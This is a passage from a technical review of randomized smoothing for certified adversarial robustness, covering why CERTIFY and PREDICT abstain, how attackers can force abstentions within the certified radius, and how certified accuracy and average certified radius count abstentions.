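The models had trained on targeted noise, so uniform noise at test time was unlike their training data. To test the effect of this mismatch, Li trained separate models on uniform noise. On CIC-IDS-2018 they reached certified accuracies of 57% and 64%, which reduces the advantage of targeted noise from 72 and 46 points to 19 and 4. On HIKARI-2021 with LLaMA3, the uniformly trained model did better, at 99% against 82%, and on RT-IoT2022 uniform training was ahead by 63 and 50 points. The paper describes the test noise for these models as uniform in one passage and targeted in another, so it is unclear what the comparison measures.

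In another control, the uniformly trained models had an average certified accuracy of 72% with noise on randomly chosen features, compared with 70% with noise on the attacker-controlled ones. Li concludes that the match between training noise and test noise matters more than the choice of features. The 68% abstention rate therefore mainly reflects a mismatch between training and test noise.

RT-IoT2022 was the hardest case, with 78% and 60% abstention even under targeted noise. Raising the number of noisy training copies from two to four cut these rates to 12% and 3%, and raised certified accuracy from 4% and 10% to 76% and 69%. But the same change raised LLaMA3's abstention rate on CIC-IDS-2018 from 8% to 16% and lowered its certified accuracy from 76% to 61%.

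The individual rates are uncertain by several percentage points. Another table in the paper, with the same σ and number of votes, gives 23.1% for Qwen3 on CIC-IDS-2018 instead of 14%, and 9.2% for LLaMA3 on HIKARI-2021 instead of 3%. Li also trained each model with only one random seed. Such variation could explain a difference between 8% and 14%, but not the one between 68% and 8%.

### Finding the cause of a high abstention rate

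An operator who saves the estimation vote counts for every class can usually tell which of three causes made CERTIFY abstain on an input.

| Cause | Sign in the estimation votes | Test | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too few votes | The candidate has more than half, but its lower bound does not exceed 1/2 | Draw ten times as many votes and see whether the bound passes 1/2 | Larger n |
| Wrong pick | Another class has more votes than the candidate | Repeat the selection with 1,000 votes and see whether the candidate changes | Larger n0 |
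| p_A at or below 1/2 | The candidate leads with less than half | Draw ten times as many votes and see whether its share stays below half | Less noise, a better base classifier, or a separate bound on the runner-up |

Vote shares are less reliable in small samples. With 200 votes, the candidate's share has a standard deviation of about 3.5 percentage points, so a class with 48% of the votes could easily have a true probability of 0.52.

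CERTIFY can abstain because it has too few votes. At α = 0.001, it has an even chance of certifying when the number of votes n is about 2.4/(p_A − 0.5)², which is about 950 for a p_A of 0.55 and 24,000 for 0.51. With 200 votes, the candidate class needs 123 of them, or 61.5%, so a shortage of votes can cause abstention on any input with p_A between 0.5 and roughly 0.6. With 100,000 votes, this range is only half a percentage point wide, so a high abstention rate almost certainly has another cause.

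Comparing the abstention rate at two sample sizes is a quick way to check whether a test set's abstentions come from too few votes. If that is the only cause, five times as many votes should divide the rate by about √5, or 2.2. Li compared 200 votes with 1,000. LLaMA3's rate on HIKARI-2021 fell from 9.2% to 4.2%, almost exactly as predicted. On CIC-IDS-2018, Qwen3's rate fell from 23.1% to 17.5%, instead of the predicted 10% or so, and LLaMA3's fell only from 9.4% to 8.8%. Most of the abstentions on CIC-IDS-2018 therefore need a remedy other than more votes.

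CERTIFY can also abstain because it selected the wrong class, which happens more often with small selection samples. If p_A is 0.65 and a single rival has the rest, CERTIFY selects the rival about 9% of the time with 20 selection votes. It then abstains on an input that 1,000 estimation votes would easily certify for the top class. With 100 selection votes, the error becomes rare. Súkeník and colleagues also recommend drawing more selection votes, since these add very little computation compared with the estimation sample. Switching to the class with the most estimation votes is safe only if the bound uses α/2.

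When p_A is at or below 1/2, running PREDICT's pairwise test on the saved votes separates two situations. If the leader passes, f favours one class, and the votes against it are spread over several others. A separate upper bound on the runner-up may then give a radius without changing the model. Súkeník and colleagues expect this to remove most abstentions at large σ, because the bounds on p_A and p_B would rarely overlap. If the leader fails with a large sample, the top two classes are nearly tied, and the operator has to change the noise or the base classifier.

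The simplest way to reduce abstention is to use less noise. On CIFAR-10, halving σ from 1.0 to 0.5 cut abstention from 29% to about 17%. Halving σ also halves the largest radius that CERTIFY can return, which is about 3.8σ with 100,000 unanimous votes.

The base classifier f can be improved without changing σ. The first check is whether f was trained on the noise it now faces. In Li's tests on CIC-IDS-2018 and HIKARI-2021, models trained only on clean traffic reached certified accuracies of 14–57%, compared with 68–100% after training on noisy copies. The training noise should match σ, and Cohen and colleagues' results suggest that too little training noise does more harm than too much. Other options are training on adversarial inputs, adding a denoiser and averaging several networks.

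An operator who lowers the abstention rate should also track wrong answers, because the smoothed classifier won't abstain if f gives the same wrong answer to every noisy copy. Li tested a LLaMA3 model trained on HIKARI-2021 on traffic from CIC-IDS-2018, and another trained on CIC-IDS-2018 on traffic from HIKARI-2021. Neither model abstained on any connection, and both were right 33.3% of the time, the same rate as guessing among three classes.

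## Abstention when the input has been altered by an attacker

The certified radius R applies to the ideal classifier g, but users get their answers from PREDICT. The classifier g returns class A whenever A is ahead by any amount, while PREDICT abstains unless A has a clear lead in the votes. An attacker can therefore make PREDICT abstain within the radius without changing g's answer. Cohen and colleagues point out that a perturbation slightly shorter than R can lower the probability of A to just over one half and raise a rival's to just under it, which makes PREDICT abstain at a high rate.

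Suppose f returns "stop sign" on 80% of noisy copies and "speed limit" on the rest, with σ = 0.5, so the certified radius is 0.42. If f has a flat boundary, an attacker can lower the probability of "stop sign" as fast as the theorem allows. The table shows how often PREDICT abstains under this attack at α = 0.001. In every row, g still returns "stop sign".

| Norm of the perturbation | Probability of "stop sign" | Abstains, n = 100 | Abstains, n = 1,000 | Abstains, n = 10,000 |
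|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.1% | practically never | practically never |
| 0.1 | 0.74 | 5% | practically never | practically never |
| 0.2 | 0.67 | 45% | practically never | practically never |
| 0.3 | 0.60 | 92% | 0.3% | practically never |
| 0.4 | 0.52 | 99.8% | 99% | 50% |
| 0.42 | 0.50 | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% |

With 100 votes, a perturbation of norm 0.3 leaves the certificate intact, but PREDICT returns a class on only about one call in thirteen. The probability of A usually falls more slowly than in this worst case, because the boundary of a real network is rarely flat.

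### A threshold and two radii

As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues suggest certifying a radius within which A leads every other class by some margin. They do not work out the details, but the proof of the radius formula contains the necessary bounds. After a perturbation of norm ‖δ‖, class A has probability at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ), and each other class has probability at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + ‖δ‖/σ). *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing* (2022) defines a certificate as any such lower bound on the probability after an attack. Turning the bound into a radius requires choosing how high the probability must stay.

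Suppose a prediction rule returns a class only when its true probability exceeds a threshold τ, and otherwise abstains. If τ is at least 1/2, at most one class can exceed it.

1. The rule still returns A as long as A's lower bound exceeds τ. Applying Φ⁻¹ to both sides gives Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ > Φ⁻¹(τ), so A keeps its place for every perturbation shorter than σ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(τ)). Call this the answer radius.
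2. The rule cannot return a rival as long as every rival's upper bound is at most τ. The same algebra gives Φ⁻¹(p_B) + ‖δ‖/σ ≤ Φ⁻¹(τ), which holds up to σ(Φ⁻¹(τ) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)). Call this the switch radius.
3. Adding the two cancels Φ⁻¹(τ) and leaves σ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)). Half of this sum is the standard radius R.

For the stop sign with p_A = 0.80, p_B = 0.15 and σ = 0.5, a threshold of 0.7 gives an answer radius of 0.5 × (0.842 − 0.524) = 0.16 and a switch radius of 0.5 × (0.524 + 1.036) = 0.78. Their average is 0.47, the standard radius. An attacker who moves the input a distance between 0.16 and 0.78 may be able to make the rule abstain but cannot make it return "speed limit".

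| τ | Answer radius | Switch radius |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.52 |
| 0.60 | 0.29 | 0.64 |
| 0.70 | 0.16 | 0.78 |
| 0.75 | 0.08 | 0.86 |
| 0.80 | 0 | 0.94 |

Raising τ increases the switch radius by exactly as much as it decreases the answer radius. Neither radius can be made larger without knowing more about f, because the worst-case classifiers in the proof reach both bounds.

The right τ depends on the loss assigned to an abstention. *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (2023) proposes a loss that depends on the size of the perturbation. Rejecting a clean input incurs the same loss as an error, and the loss never increases as the perturbation grows. In the simplest version, rejection incurs the full loss below a cut-off and none above it. If the cut-off is 0.16, the rule with τ = 0.7 incurs no loss on the stop sign against any attack up to norm 0.78. If the cut-off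 is 0.29, τ must drop to 0.6, and the rule incurs no loss only up to norm 0.64.

Cohen and colleagues asked for a lead over the other classes, which is slightly different from a threshold. A class with probability above 0.7 leads every other class by more than 0.4. Requiring the 0.4 lead directly means finding the distance at which A's lower bound is 0.4 above the rival's upper bound. This distance has no simple formula, but solving for it numerically gives 0.21 for the stop sign, compared with 0.16 under the threshold rule. The distance is larger because the 5% of votes that go to minor classes count against A under the threshold rule but don't reduce its lead over "speed limit".

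*Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing* (Kumar, Levine and Feizi, 2020) certifies a radius within which the average confidence score of a class, or its margin over another class, stays above a chosen level. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, using the whole distribution of the scores gave much larger radii than using only their average. If each score is a vote of 0 or 1, the average is the vote share and determines the whole distribution, so the threshold version reduces to the answer radius.

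A sampled version of the rule can run CERTIFY with τ in place of 1/2. Up to the switch radius, it returns a rival with probability at most α for any number of votes, but the answer radius depends on that number. With τ = 0.7 and α = 0.001, the candidate needs 745 of 1,000 estimation votes, so the distance within which the stop sign gets its answer at least 95% of the time drops from 0.16 to 0.06. With 10,000 votes, that distance is 0.13.

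### What a small number of votes costs

PREDICT has no fixed τ, but its number of votes has a similar effect. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* describes a trade-off between the chance of wrongly claiming robustness (α), the chance of wrongly failing to claim it (β), and the number of samples. For a system under attack, β is the chance of abstaining when g has an answer.

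Suppose an operator wants PREDICT to answer at least 95% of the time, so β = 5%. With two classes and α = 0.001, class A must then keep a probability p well above one half, and the certified radius shrinks by σΦ⁻¹(p).

| Votes | Probability A must keep | Loss of radius | Radius left for the stop sign, out of 0.42 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.739 | 0.64σ | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | 0.578 | 0.20σ | 0.32 |
| 10,000 | 0.525 | 0.06σ | 0.39 |

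The loss is approximately 6.2σ/√n. At a small distance s inside the boundary, A's guaranteed lead is about 0.8s/σ. PREDICT needs a lead of about 4.9/√n to answer 95% of the time, so s must be at least about 6.2σ/√n. At 100,000 votes the loss is about 0.02σ. At 100 votes, an input with p_A below 0.739 fails the 95% requirement even if it is unaltered.

The same strip exists on the far side of the boundary. With 100 votes, the attacker has to go at least 0.64σ beyond the certified radius to make PREDICT return "speed limit" 95% of the time. For the stop sign, that means a perturbation of size 0.74. With 10,000 votes, a perturbation of size 0.45 can be enough. A small n therefore makes it easier for the attacker to force an abstention but harder to force a wrong answer.

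CERTIFY abstains in a wider strip than its 100,000 estimation votes alone would produce, because its 100 selection votes often pick the wrong class near a tie. For CERTIFY to return a certificate 95% of the time, class A must keep a probability of about 0.58. This means a loss of 0.20σ, the same as for PREDICT with 1,000 votes. Raising the selection sample to 1,000 votes cuts the loss to about 0.07σ.

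Procedures that draw more votes for close calls narrow the strip of inputs near the boundary where the classifier abstains. But they also let an attacker force extra computation. If the procedure starts with 1,000 votes and stops at 100,000, an image placed next to the boundary takes a hundred times as much computation as an easy one. On the hardware Cohen and colleagues used, that is nearly two minutes instead of about one second.

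*RRISE* avoids voting at prediction time by training a second network, called a surrogate, that gives a class and a radius in a single run. Wherever the surrogate's radius is positive, its class provably matches g's. But an altered input next to g's boundary has almost no true radius, so this guarantee is least likely to apply to the inputs an attacker would choose.

### Attacks on smoothing with few votes

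The calculations so far assume an attacker who knows exactly which direction lowers A's probability fastest. In *Randomized Smoothing under Attack*, Maho, Furon and Le Merrer (2022) tested attackers who see only the labels that a sampled classifier returns. They object that the certificate applies to the ideal classifier, which "does not exist in practice". Near the boundary, the sampled classifier can return different outputs for the same image on successive calls, so the usual definition of an adversarial example no longer fits.

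Under their replacement definition, a point is adversarial at confidence level 80% if the sampled classifier disagrees there with g's answer on the original image in at least 80% of calls. With a majority vote over about 100 copies, this requires a rival probability of about 0.54, so the point must be at least 0.10σ beyond the certified radius. For PREDICT at α = 0.001 to return the wrong class in 80% of calls, the rival probability must be about 0.70, which puts the point at least 0.53σ beyond the radius.

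Maho and colleagues attacked 200 ImageNet photographs with three methods, RayS, SurFree and HSJA, and allowed up to 2,000 queries per image. The classifier was a ResNet-50, a standard image network, smoothed at σ = 0.05, which lowered accuracy by 3 points, or σ = 0.15, which lowered it by 12 points. They also smoothed a version trained on noisy images at σ = 0.25. The sampled classifier returned the majority vote and never abstained.

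Their results differ from what the certificates would suggest:

- The attacks needed perturbations at least 30 times as long as the certified radius.
- Fewer votes made the classifier harder to attack with all three methods.
- More noise reduced accuracy without much improving resistance. Against RayS, the network trained on noise did worse than the plain ResNet-50 with no smoothing at all.

The second result comes from the binary search that all three methods use to find the boundary. The search tests the midpoint between an image with the right label and one with the wrong label, then repeats on the half where the label changes. With few votes, the labels near the boundary are partly random, so the search ends in the wrong place. HSJA is affected more than RayS because it needs a point exactly on the boundary to estimate the best direction.

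The factor of 30 is weak evidence of how close the nearest damaging perturbation is, because an attack that sees only labels or stops after 2,000 queries can miss it. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) cites the same work as evidence of a gap between measured and certified robustness. It tries to close the gap by certifying larger radii for base classifiers whose output can change only at a limited rate. The random labels are also a limited obstacle, since an attacker can remove much of the randomness by repeating each query and taking the most common label, though this requires more queries.

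Maho and colleagues' conclusion that a small number of votes is enough applies to a majority vote when the attacker wants a wrong label. If the system runs PREDICT and the attacker only wants it to stop answering, using few votes helps the attacker, because the strip where PREDICT abstains is ten times as wide at 100 votes as at 10,000. The attacker also learns from each abstention that the boundary is near, which a majority vote would not reveal.

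Attackers can search far more efficiently if they have access to the network's gradients, which show how each pixel affects the output. Cohen and colleagues ran a simple gradient-based attack on their ImageNet classifier, with 20 steps and 1,000 noisy copies per step. The attack maximized the average loss of f as a stand-in for changing the vote, and they left stronger attacks to others.

In *Et Tu Certifications*, Cullen, Liu and colleagues (2023) built an attack that uses the certificates and searches for a wrong answer in two stages.

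1. Reduce the difference between the probabilities of the top two classes while the original class still leads. Each step is longer than the certified radius at the current point, since no shorter step can change the class.
2. Once the class has changed, move back towards the original image. Any step shorter than the certified radius around the wrong answer keeps it wrong, so the attacker can shorten the perturbation without checking every point.

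Against smoothed and other classifiers, the attack produced the smallest adversarial perturbation 74% more often than comparable attacks and reduced the median norm by more than 10%. Stage 1 searches for points where g keeps its answer by a tiny lead, so an attacker who wants only an abstention can stop after that stage.

Cullen and colleagues require the final image to have its own certificate, reasoning that a radius of zero would probably prompt an inspection. They recommend keeping certificates and class probabilities secret. An operator of PREDICT who followed this advice would return a class or an abstention and withhold the vote counts.

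Abstention gives no protection against an attacker who can change an image by much more than its certified radius. *Breaking certified defenses* (2020) creates images for which most noisy copies are assigned the same wrong class, so CERTIFY returns that class with a large radius. The changes are large in Euclidean norm, so the original image's certificate remains true.

### When forced abstention does harm

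Whether an abstention counts as a successful attack depends on its consequences. *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (2017) separates integrity violations, where an attacker gets something past the classifier, from availability violations, where legitimate users lose access to a service. Forced abstention is an availability violation when the attacker alters someone else's input. A person who puts a sticker on a stop sign may be content if passing cars cannot read it. An attacker who slightly alters every photograph sent to an automated system could make it abstain on almost all of them, although each photograph still has a valid certificate.

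An attacker who forces an abstention does little harm if the system then does something safe. A car that slows down at a sign it can't read loses some time, but if it ignores the sign, the attacker gets the same result as from a wrong answer. *When Not to Classify* (2017) argues that rejecting an attacked input can be the decision with the least serious consequences, for instance when it leads to a cautious action instead of an aggressive one in medicine, robotics or finance. A rejection can also reveal less to someone trying to copy the classifier.

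The most serious case is a fallback that is easier to fool than the smoothed classifier. Suppose a platform scans uploads with PREDICT and passes every abstention to an ordinary, undefended network. An attacker then needs a perturbation inside the certified radius that lowers the probability of the right class to near one half and also misleads the ordinary network. PREDICT's error guarantee still holds because it abstained, but the system gives a wrong answer.

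*On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers* (2022) demonstrates this kind of attack on cascades, which try several certified models in order and return the prediction of the first one that can certify the input. The attack searches for a perturbation at which every earlier model fails to certify and a later model certifies the wrong class. It can succeed within the distance that the cascade supposedly certifies, even though each model's certificate is sound. The same problem can arise when a smoothed classifier is followed by one with less noise. The combination has a guarantee only if the proof covers the switch between them.

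Sending abstentions to a person avoids a weak fallback, but an attacker can fill the queue, and attacks are hard to pick out from the abstentions that ordinary images cause. In *Position*, Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue that a certificate does not show whether an input was attacked, since altered inputs can have certificates too, and that the only reliable signal is a missing certificate. That signal is weak when there are few votes. If one ImageNet image in a thousand is an attack that always causes abstention, attacks make up less than 1% of abstentions at 100 votes, because PREDICT also abstains on 12% of unaltered images. At 10,000 votes, it abstains on 1% of unaltered images, and attacks make up about 9% of abstentions.

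Tests of a defence also need to state whether forced abstention counts as a success for the attacker. *Playing it Safe* (2019) counts an attack as successful only if the classifier gives a wrong answer and does not abstain, which suits a system with a safe fallback. For a service that has to keep answering, this criterion would count an outage as a success for the defence, even if the attacker wanted to cause one. *Robust Privacy* (2026) uses smoothing to keep attackers from extracting private information or copying a model. Its experiments require the smoothed model to always return a label, because otherwise an attack might fail only because the model refused to answer.

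## How abstentions count in certified accuracy

Scoring a smoothed classifier on unaltered inputs also means deciding how to count abstentions. The usual score, certified accuracy, counts each one as a failure.

Certified accuracy at radius r is the share of test inputs for which g returns the input's correct class everywhere within distance r. Nobody can compute g exactly, so Cohen and colleagues report an approximate version, the share of test inputs for which CERTIFY returns the correct class with a radius of at least r. Most later papers report the same quantity but drop the word "approximate". Under this measure, an abstention counts the same as a wrong answer.

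An abstention also scores zero at radius 0, where every certificate meets the radius condition because its radius is positive. Cohen and colleagues call certified accuracy at radius 0 the standard accuracy of the smoothed classifier g. However, g itself never abstains, so its accuracy is higher by roughly the share of inputs on which g is right and CERTIFY abstains.

*MACER* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2020) splits the certified error of g into inputs that g gets wrong and inputs that g gets right but with too small a radius. An abstention could belong to either group. If CERTIFY abstains on a photograph of a stop sign, g may be wrong, or it may be right with a p_A of 0.45. Certified accuracy does not distinguish the two cases.

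### Two systems on 1,000 inputs

Suppose system A answers 600 of 1,000 inputs correctly and 100 wrongly, and abstains on 300. System B answers 630 correctly and 300 wrongly, and abstains on 70.

| Score | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Certified accuracy at radius 0 | 60.0% | 63.0% |
| Coverage (share of inputs answered) | 70.0% | 93.0% |
| Accuracy among the inputs answered | 85.7% | 67.7% |
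| Right answers minus wrong answers, per input | 0.50 | 0.33 |

System B has higher certified accuracy, while system A has higher accuracy among answered inputs, which is 1 minus the selective risk. A's certified accuracy would still be 60% if all 300 abstentions became wrong answers.

The last row shows one way to combine the two kinds of failure, with 1 point for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. If a wrong answer instead loses c points, A scores 600 − 100c and B scores 630 − 300c. These are equal at c = 0.15, so A is better whenever a wrong answer does more than 0.15 times as much harm as a right answer does good. Certified accuracy corresponds to c = 0, which suits few applications where people want a certificate.

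Accuracy among answered inputs has the opposite weakness, because a system that answers one easy input correctly and abstains on the other 999 scores 100%. Neither score is informative without the abstention rate.

The ranking can also change when only the number of votes differs. In the 2019 ImageNet test of PREDICT, raising the number of votes from 100 to 10,000 increased the share of images labeled correctly by 4 percentage points. But accuracy among the images PREDICT answered fell from about 74% with 100 votes to 71% with 1,000 and 70% with 10,000, because with fewer votes it abstains on more images where the vote is close, and g often misclassifies those images.

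*Robust Privacy* has a similar pair of results, for a classifier that flags high-risk patients in insurance records. At σ = 1.0, raising the number of votes from 1,000 to 5,000 raised accuracy from 81.95% to 84.21% and cut abstention from 8.12% to 3.63%. The description of the experiment does not specify whether "accuracy" counts abstentions as errors, but it almost certainly does. If accuracy covered only the records answered, right answers would have risen from 75.3% to 81.2% of all records, a gain of 5.9 points, although abstentions fell by only 4.5 points. The remaining gain would have to come from wrong answers becoming right, which almost never happens when votes are added. If abstentions do count as errors, accuracy among the records answered fell from 89.2% to 87.4% as the number of votes rose.

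### Average certified radius

Certified accuracy has a separate value at each radius, and the average certified radius (ACR) condenses these values into one number. ACR is the sum of the certified radii of all correctly classified inputs, divided by the total number of test inputs, so wrong answers and abstentions count as zero. If system A's 600 right answers out of 1,000 inputs had a mean radius of 0.5, its ACR would be 0.30. Averaging over the right answers alone would give 0.5, so a paper should state which inputs its average includes.

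ACR equals the area under the curve of certified accuracy against radius. With m test inputs, an input with radius 0.5 raises that curve by 1/m at every radius up to 0.5, which adds 0.5/m to the area. An abstention adds nothing at any radius.

*Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (2024) argues that researchers should stop using ACR. Sun, Mao and colleagues found ten papers from major conferences between 2020 and 2024 that customized a model and claimed the best results so far. Eight of these used ACR, and seven based the claim on it alone, without improving certified accuracy at every radius.

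A major objection to average certified radius (ACR) is that large radii on easy inputs add far more to it than certificates on hard ones. With 100,000 votes and σ = 1, raising p_A from 0.99 to 0.999 lengthens the radius from 2.3 to 3.0. This adds as much to ACR as raising another input's p_A from 0 to 0.76, which would turn a failure into a solid certificate. Turning an abstention into a certificate at p_A = 0.55 adds only about 0.11. A researcher who wants a higher ACR therefore has little reason to reduce abstentions near the boundary.

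In the extreme case, a classifier that ignores its input can have a higher ACR than one that favors the right class on every input. Suppose a test set has two equally common classes. Classifier 1 always returns the same class, so its votes are unanimous and it is right on half the inputs. Classifier 2 gives the right class a probability of 0.9 on every input. Sun and colleagues compare the two classifiers' ACR at σ = 1 and α = 0.001.

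| Votes | Classifier 1 (always the same class) | Classifier 2 (p_A = 0.9 everywhere) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

The lead changes twice, and classifier 1 stays ahead above 200 votes because unanimous votes certify larger radii as the number of votes grows, while the radius of classifier 2 cannot exceed 1.28. Certified accuracy at radius 0 is about 50% for classifier 1 and 100% for classifier 2 at all of these sample sizes.

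The effect also appears in trained networks. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 1.0, Sun and colleagues compared ordinary training on noisy images with a method they built to raise ACR by discarding hard images during training and concentrating on easy ones.

| Training | ACR | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, with noise | 0.534 | 51.5% | 36.5% | 23.8% | 6.0% |
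| Concentrated on easy images | 0.844 | 42.0% | 36.5% | 31.1% | 20.6% |

The second method raises ACR by 58%, but CERTIFY gives a wrong answer or abstains on another 9.5 percentage points of the images at radius 0. The certified-accuracy curves cross at radius 0.5, so the better network depends on the size of the perturbations the user expects. Sun and colleagues accept that the gains at large radii are real progress.

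They propose two replacements. When papers use the same n and α, each should report the best certified accuracy at each radius, choosing σ separately for each. When n or α varies, papers should report the distribution of p_A over the test set, estimated with many votes, such as 100,000. If one model has a larger share of inputs with p_A above every threshold from 0.5 to 1, it is better at any number of votes.

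The distribution of p_A helps predict abstention, because the share of inputs above the vote threshold, such as 0.505 for 100,000 votes, shows how many CERTIFY can certify with a given sample. But p_A in this proposal is the probability of the correct class. If it is 0.3, a wrong class may have probability 0.7, which gives a wrong answer, or every class may be below one half, which gives an abstention. Also publishing the distribution for the most likely class would distinguish these cases.

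### Why CERTIFY scores 67% and PREDICT 69%

On ImageNet at σ = 0.25, Cohen and colleagues report 67% accuracy for CERTIFY at radius 0 with 100,000 votes and 69% for PREDICT with 10,000. Both figures count abstentions as errors.

The one-half rule is a likely cause. PREDICT can return the right class when that class leads with less than half the votes, but CERTIFY abstains in that case.

CERTIFY also loses images when its 100 selection votes pick the wrong class. With 100 votes, PREDICT abstained on 12% of images, mostly those with a lead below about one third. If leads of every size in that range are equally common, 100 selection votes pick the wrong class on roughly 1.4% of images. The right label leads on a little over a third of such close images, so by this rough estimate wrong picks lower CERTIFY's accuracy by about half a point. PREDICT loses about a third of a point through abstentions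 at 10,000 votes, so the two losses nearly cancel.

This leaves the one-half rule or chance to explain almost the whole gap. The published figures are rounded to whole percentages, so the unrounded gap could be anywhere from 1 to 3 points. CERTIFY ran on 500 images, and the paper does not give the number for PREDICT. If PREDICT ran on different images, a 2-point gap would be unremarkable, because a score of 67% on 500 random images has a standard deviation of 2.1 points. If it ran on the same 500, the gap is about ten images.

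An operator could use the saved votes to count the images on which the right class passes the pairwise test but has less than half of the estimation votes. Such images should be more common with heavier noise. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* notes that the full radius formula, which includes p_B, gives more accurate radii, especially at large σ. Papers that take CERTIFY's score at radius 0 as the accuracy a user will see may therefore understate that accuracy, probably by more as σ grows.

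### A lower bound for the whole test set

Each certificate is false with probability at most α, so some of the inputs that count towards approximate certified accuracy may not deserve to. Cohen and colleagues prove a lower bound on the true certified accuracy that allows for this. Let m be the number of test inputs and Y the number for which CERTIFY returns the correct class with a large enough radius. With probability at least 1 − ρ over the noise in CERTIFY,

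true certified accuracy ≥ [Y/m − α − √(2α(1 − α) ln(1/ρ)/m) − ln(1/ρ)/(3m)] / (1 − α).

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and ρ is the chance, chosen by the user, that the bound fails for the test set as a whole. The terms have the following roles:

- Y/m is the approximate certified accuracy.
- The first α is the largest share of false certificates to expect on average.
- The square root allows for an unlucky run with more false certificates than average. It shrinks as the test set grows.
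- The term with 3m comes from Bernstein's inequality, which bounds how far a sum of independent random quantities can stray above its average. It matters mainly for small test sets.
- Dividing by 1 − α corrects an overcharge. The first α allows for false certificates on all m inputs, but only inputs on which g is wrong or not robust at radius r can produce one.

The proof divides the inputs into those that g classifies correctly and robustly and those it does not. It uses Bernstein's inequality to bound how many inputs in the second group can receive a false certificate, then subtracts that bound from Y. What remains must come from inputs in the first group.

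On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of 500 images at radius 0.5. With α = ρ = 0.001, ln(1/ρ) is 6.908, so the square-root term is 0.00525 and the last term is 0.00461. The lower bound is (0.49 − 0.001 − 0.00525 − 0.00461) / 0.999 = 0.4796, so the true certified accuracy on these images is at least about 48.0%, or 240 images.

With 10,000 images and the same 49%, the square root falls to 0.00117 and the last term to 0.00023. The bound rises to 48.8%. An unlimited test set would give 48.9%, because the average share of false certificates does not shrink as the test set grows.

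| α in each call | Lower bound, 500 inputs | Lower bound, 10,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 48.0% | 48.8% |
| 0.01 | 46.3% | 48.1% |
| 0.05 | 42.0% | 45.4% |

At α = 0.001, the correction is about one percentage point, which Cohen and colleagues call negligible. At α = 0.05 with 500 inputs, it is seven points, larger than many claimed improvements. An exact binomial calculation gives a slightly tighter bound than Bernstein's inequality. If 245 of 500 images are certified at α = ρ = 0.001, it guarantees that at least 242 of those certificates are true, for a certified accuracy of 48.4%.

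The bound holds for one radius at a time. Replacing ρ with ρ/10 makes it hold at ten radii simultaneously and lowers it from 48.0% to 47.7%. The proof also assumes that the results for different inputs are independent, so it does not cover a test that reuses one set of noise for every input.

There is no matching upper bound. g may well classify an input correctly and robustly even though CERTIFY abstains on it, and the theorem does not count such inputs as correct. In a test with many abstentions, the true certified accuracy of g can be far above both the approximate score and the lower bound.

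The theorem covers only the noise in CERTIFY, for a fixed set of test inputs. A claim about accuracy on new photographs must also account for the choice of test images. *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier* (Jin, Yi and Huang, 2025) separates these by defining one error over the whole distribution of inputs and another over a finite set. For a certified accuracy of 49% on 500 randomly chosen images, the ordinary 95% confidence interval is about ±4.4 percentage points, several times the correction for false certificates. With 10,000 images, it is about ±1 point.

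### Comparing scores with different numbers of votes

Fewer votes mean lower bounds on p_A, smaller radii and more abstentions, so certified accuracy falls. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) estimates the size of this loss. A certificate of radius R₀ requires p_A to be at least p₀ = Φ(R₀/σ). If p₀ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.5 and 1, using n votes instead of unlimited votes lowers certified accuracy by at most about z/√n on average, where z is 3.09 for α = 0.001.

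This gives a loss of 1 point at 100,000 votes, 3 points at 10,000 and 10 points at 1,000. A paper that draws 10,000 votes may report a certified accuracy two points lower than one that draws 100,000, even if their smoothed classifiers are equally good. These losses are averages over many radii. The loss at a particular radius depends on how many inputs have a p_A just above the required value. At radius 0, the lost inputs are abstentions.

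The number of votes also sets the largest radius that CERTIFY can return. At α = 0.001, this is 3.8σ with 100,000 votes, 3.2σ with 10,000 and 2.5σ with 1,000. Certified accuracy is zero beyond that radius, however robust g is. Inputs with unanimous votes all receive the largest radius, so whether they count there depends on whether the definition requires a radius "at least r" or "greater than r". Cohen and colleagues use "at least" in their main text and "greater than" in their appendix.

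The n in the calculation can also differ from the n a paper reports. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (2026) audits the released code of AuditVotes, a method that discards low-confidence votes. The code removes these votes before counting, then computes the lower bound as if the remaining votes were the whole sample. This bound applies to a class's probability among the kept votes, but the radius theorem requires its probability among all votes.

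Computing the candidate's share from only the votes that survive the filter, instead of from all votes, can turn an abstention into a certificate. Suppose 40,000 of 100,000 votes survive, with 30,000 for the candidate and 10,000 for a rival. Ignoring sampling error, the candidate has 75% of the surviving votes, which gives a radius of 0.67σ. It has 30% of all 100,000 votes, so the one-half rule would abstain. The full formula, with probabilities of 0.30 and 0.10, gives a smaller radius of 0.38σ.

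The audit also found that filtering lowered the accuracy of the selected label on CIFAR-10 from 78.7% to 76.0%. Reporting the number of votes drawn and the number counted would reveal such cases.

### When to report abstentions and when to force an answer

*Robust Privacy* (January 2026) handles abstention differently across its experiments. It uses smoothing to hide details of an input from anyone who sees the classifier's answer. With a larger certified radius, more nearby inputs share that answer, so the paper measures privacy by the radius.

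The paper reports abstentions when it measures radii. An input on which certification fails has no radius at the chosen confidence level, and leaving such inputs out would overstate the guarantee. At σ = 1.0 and 1,000 votes, a median radius computed only over the answered inputs would exclude 8% of inputs, the ones with the least protection.

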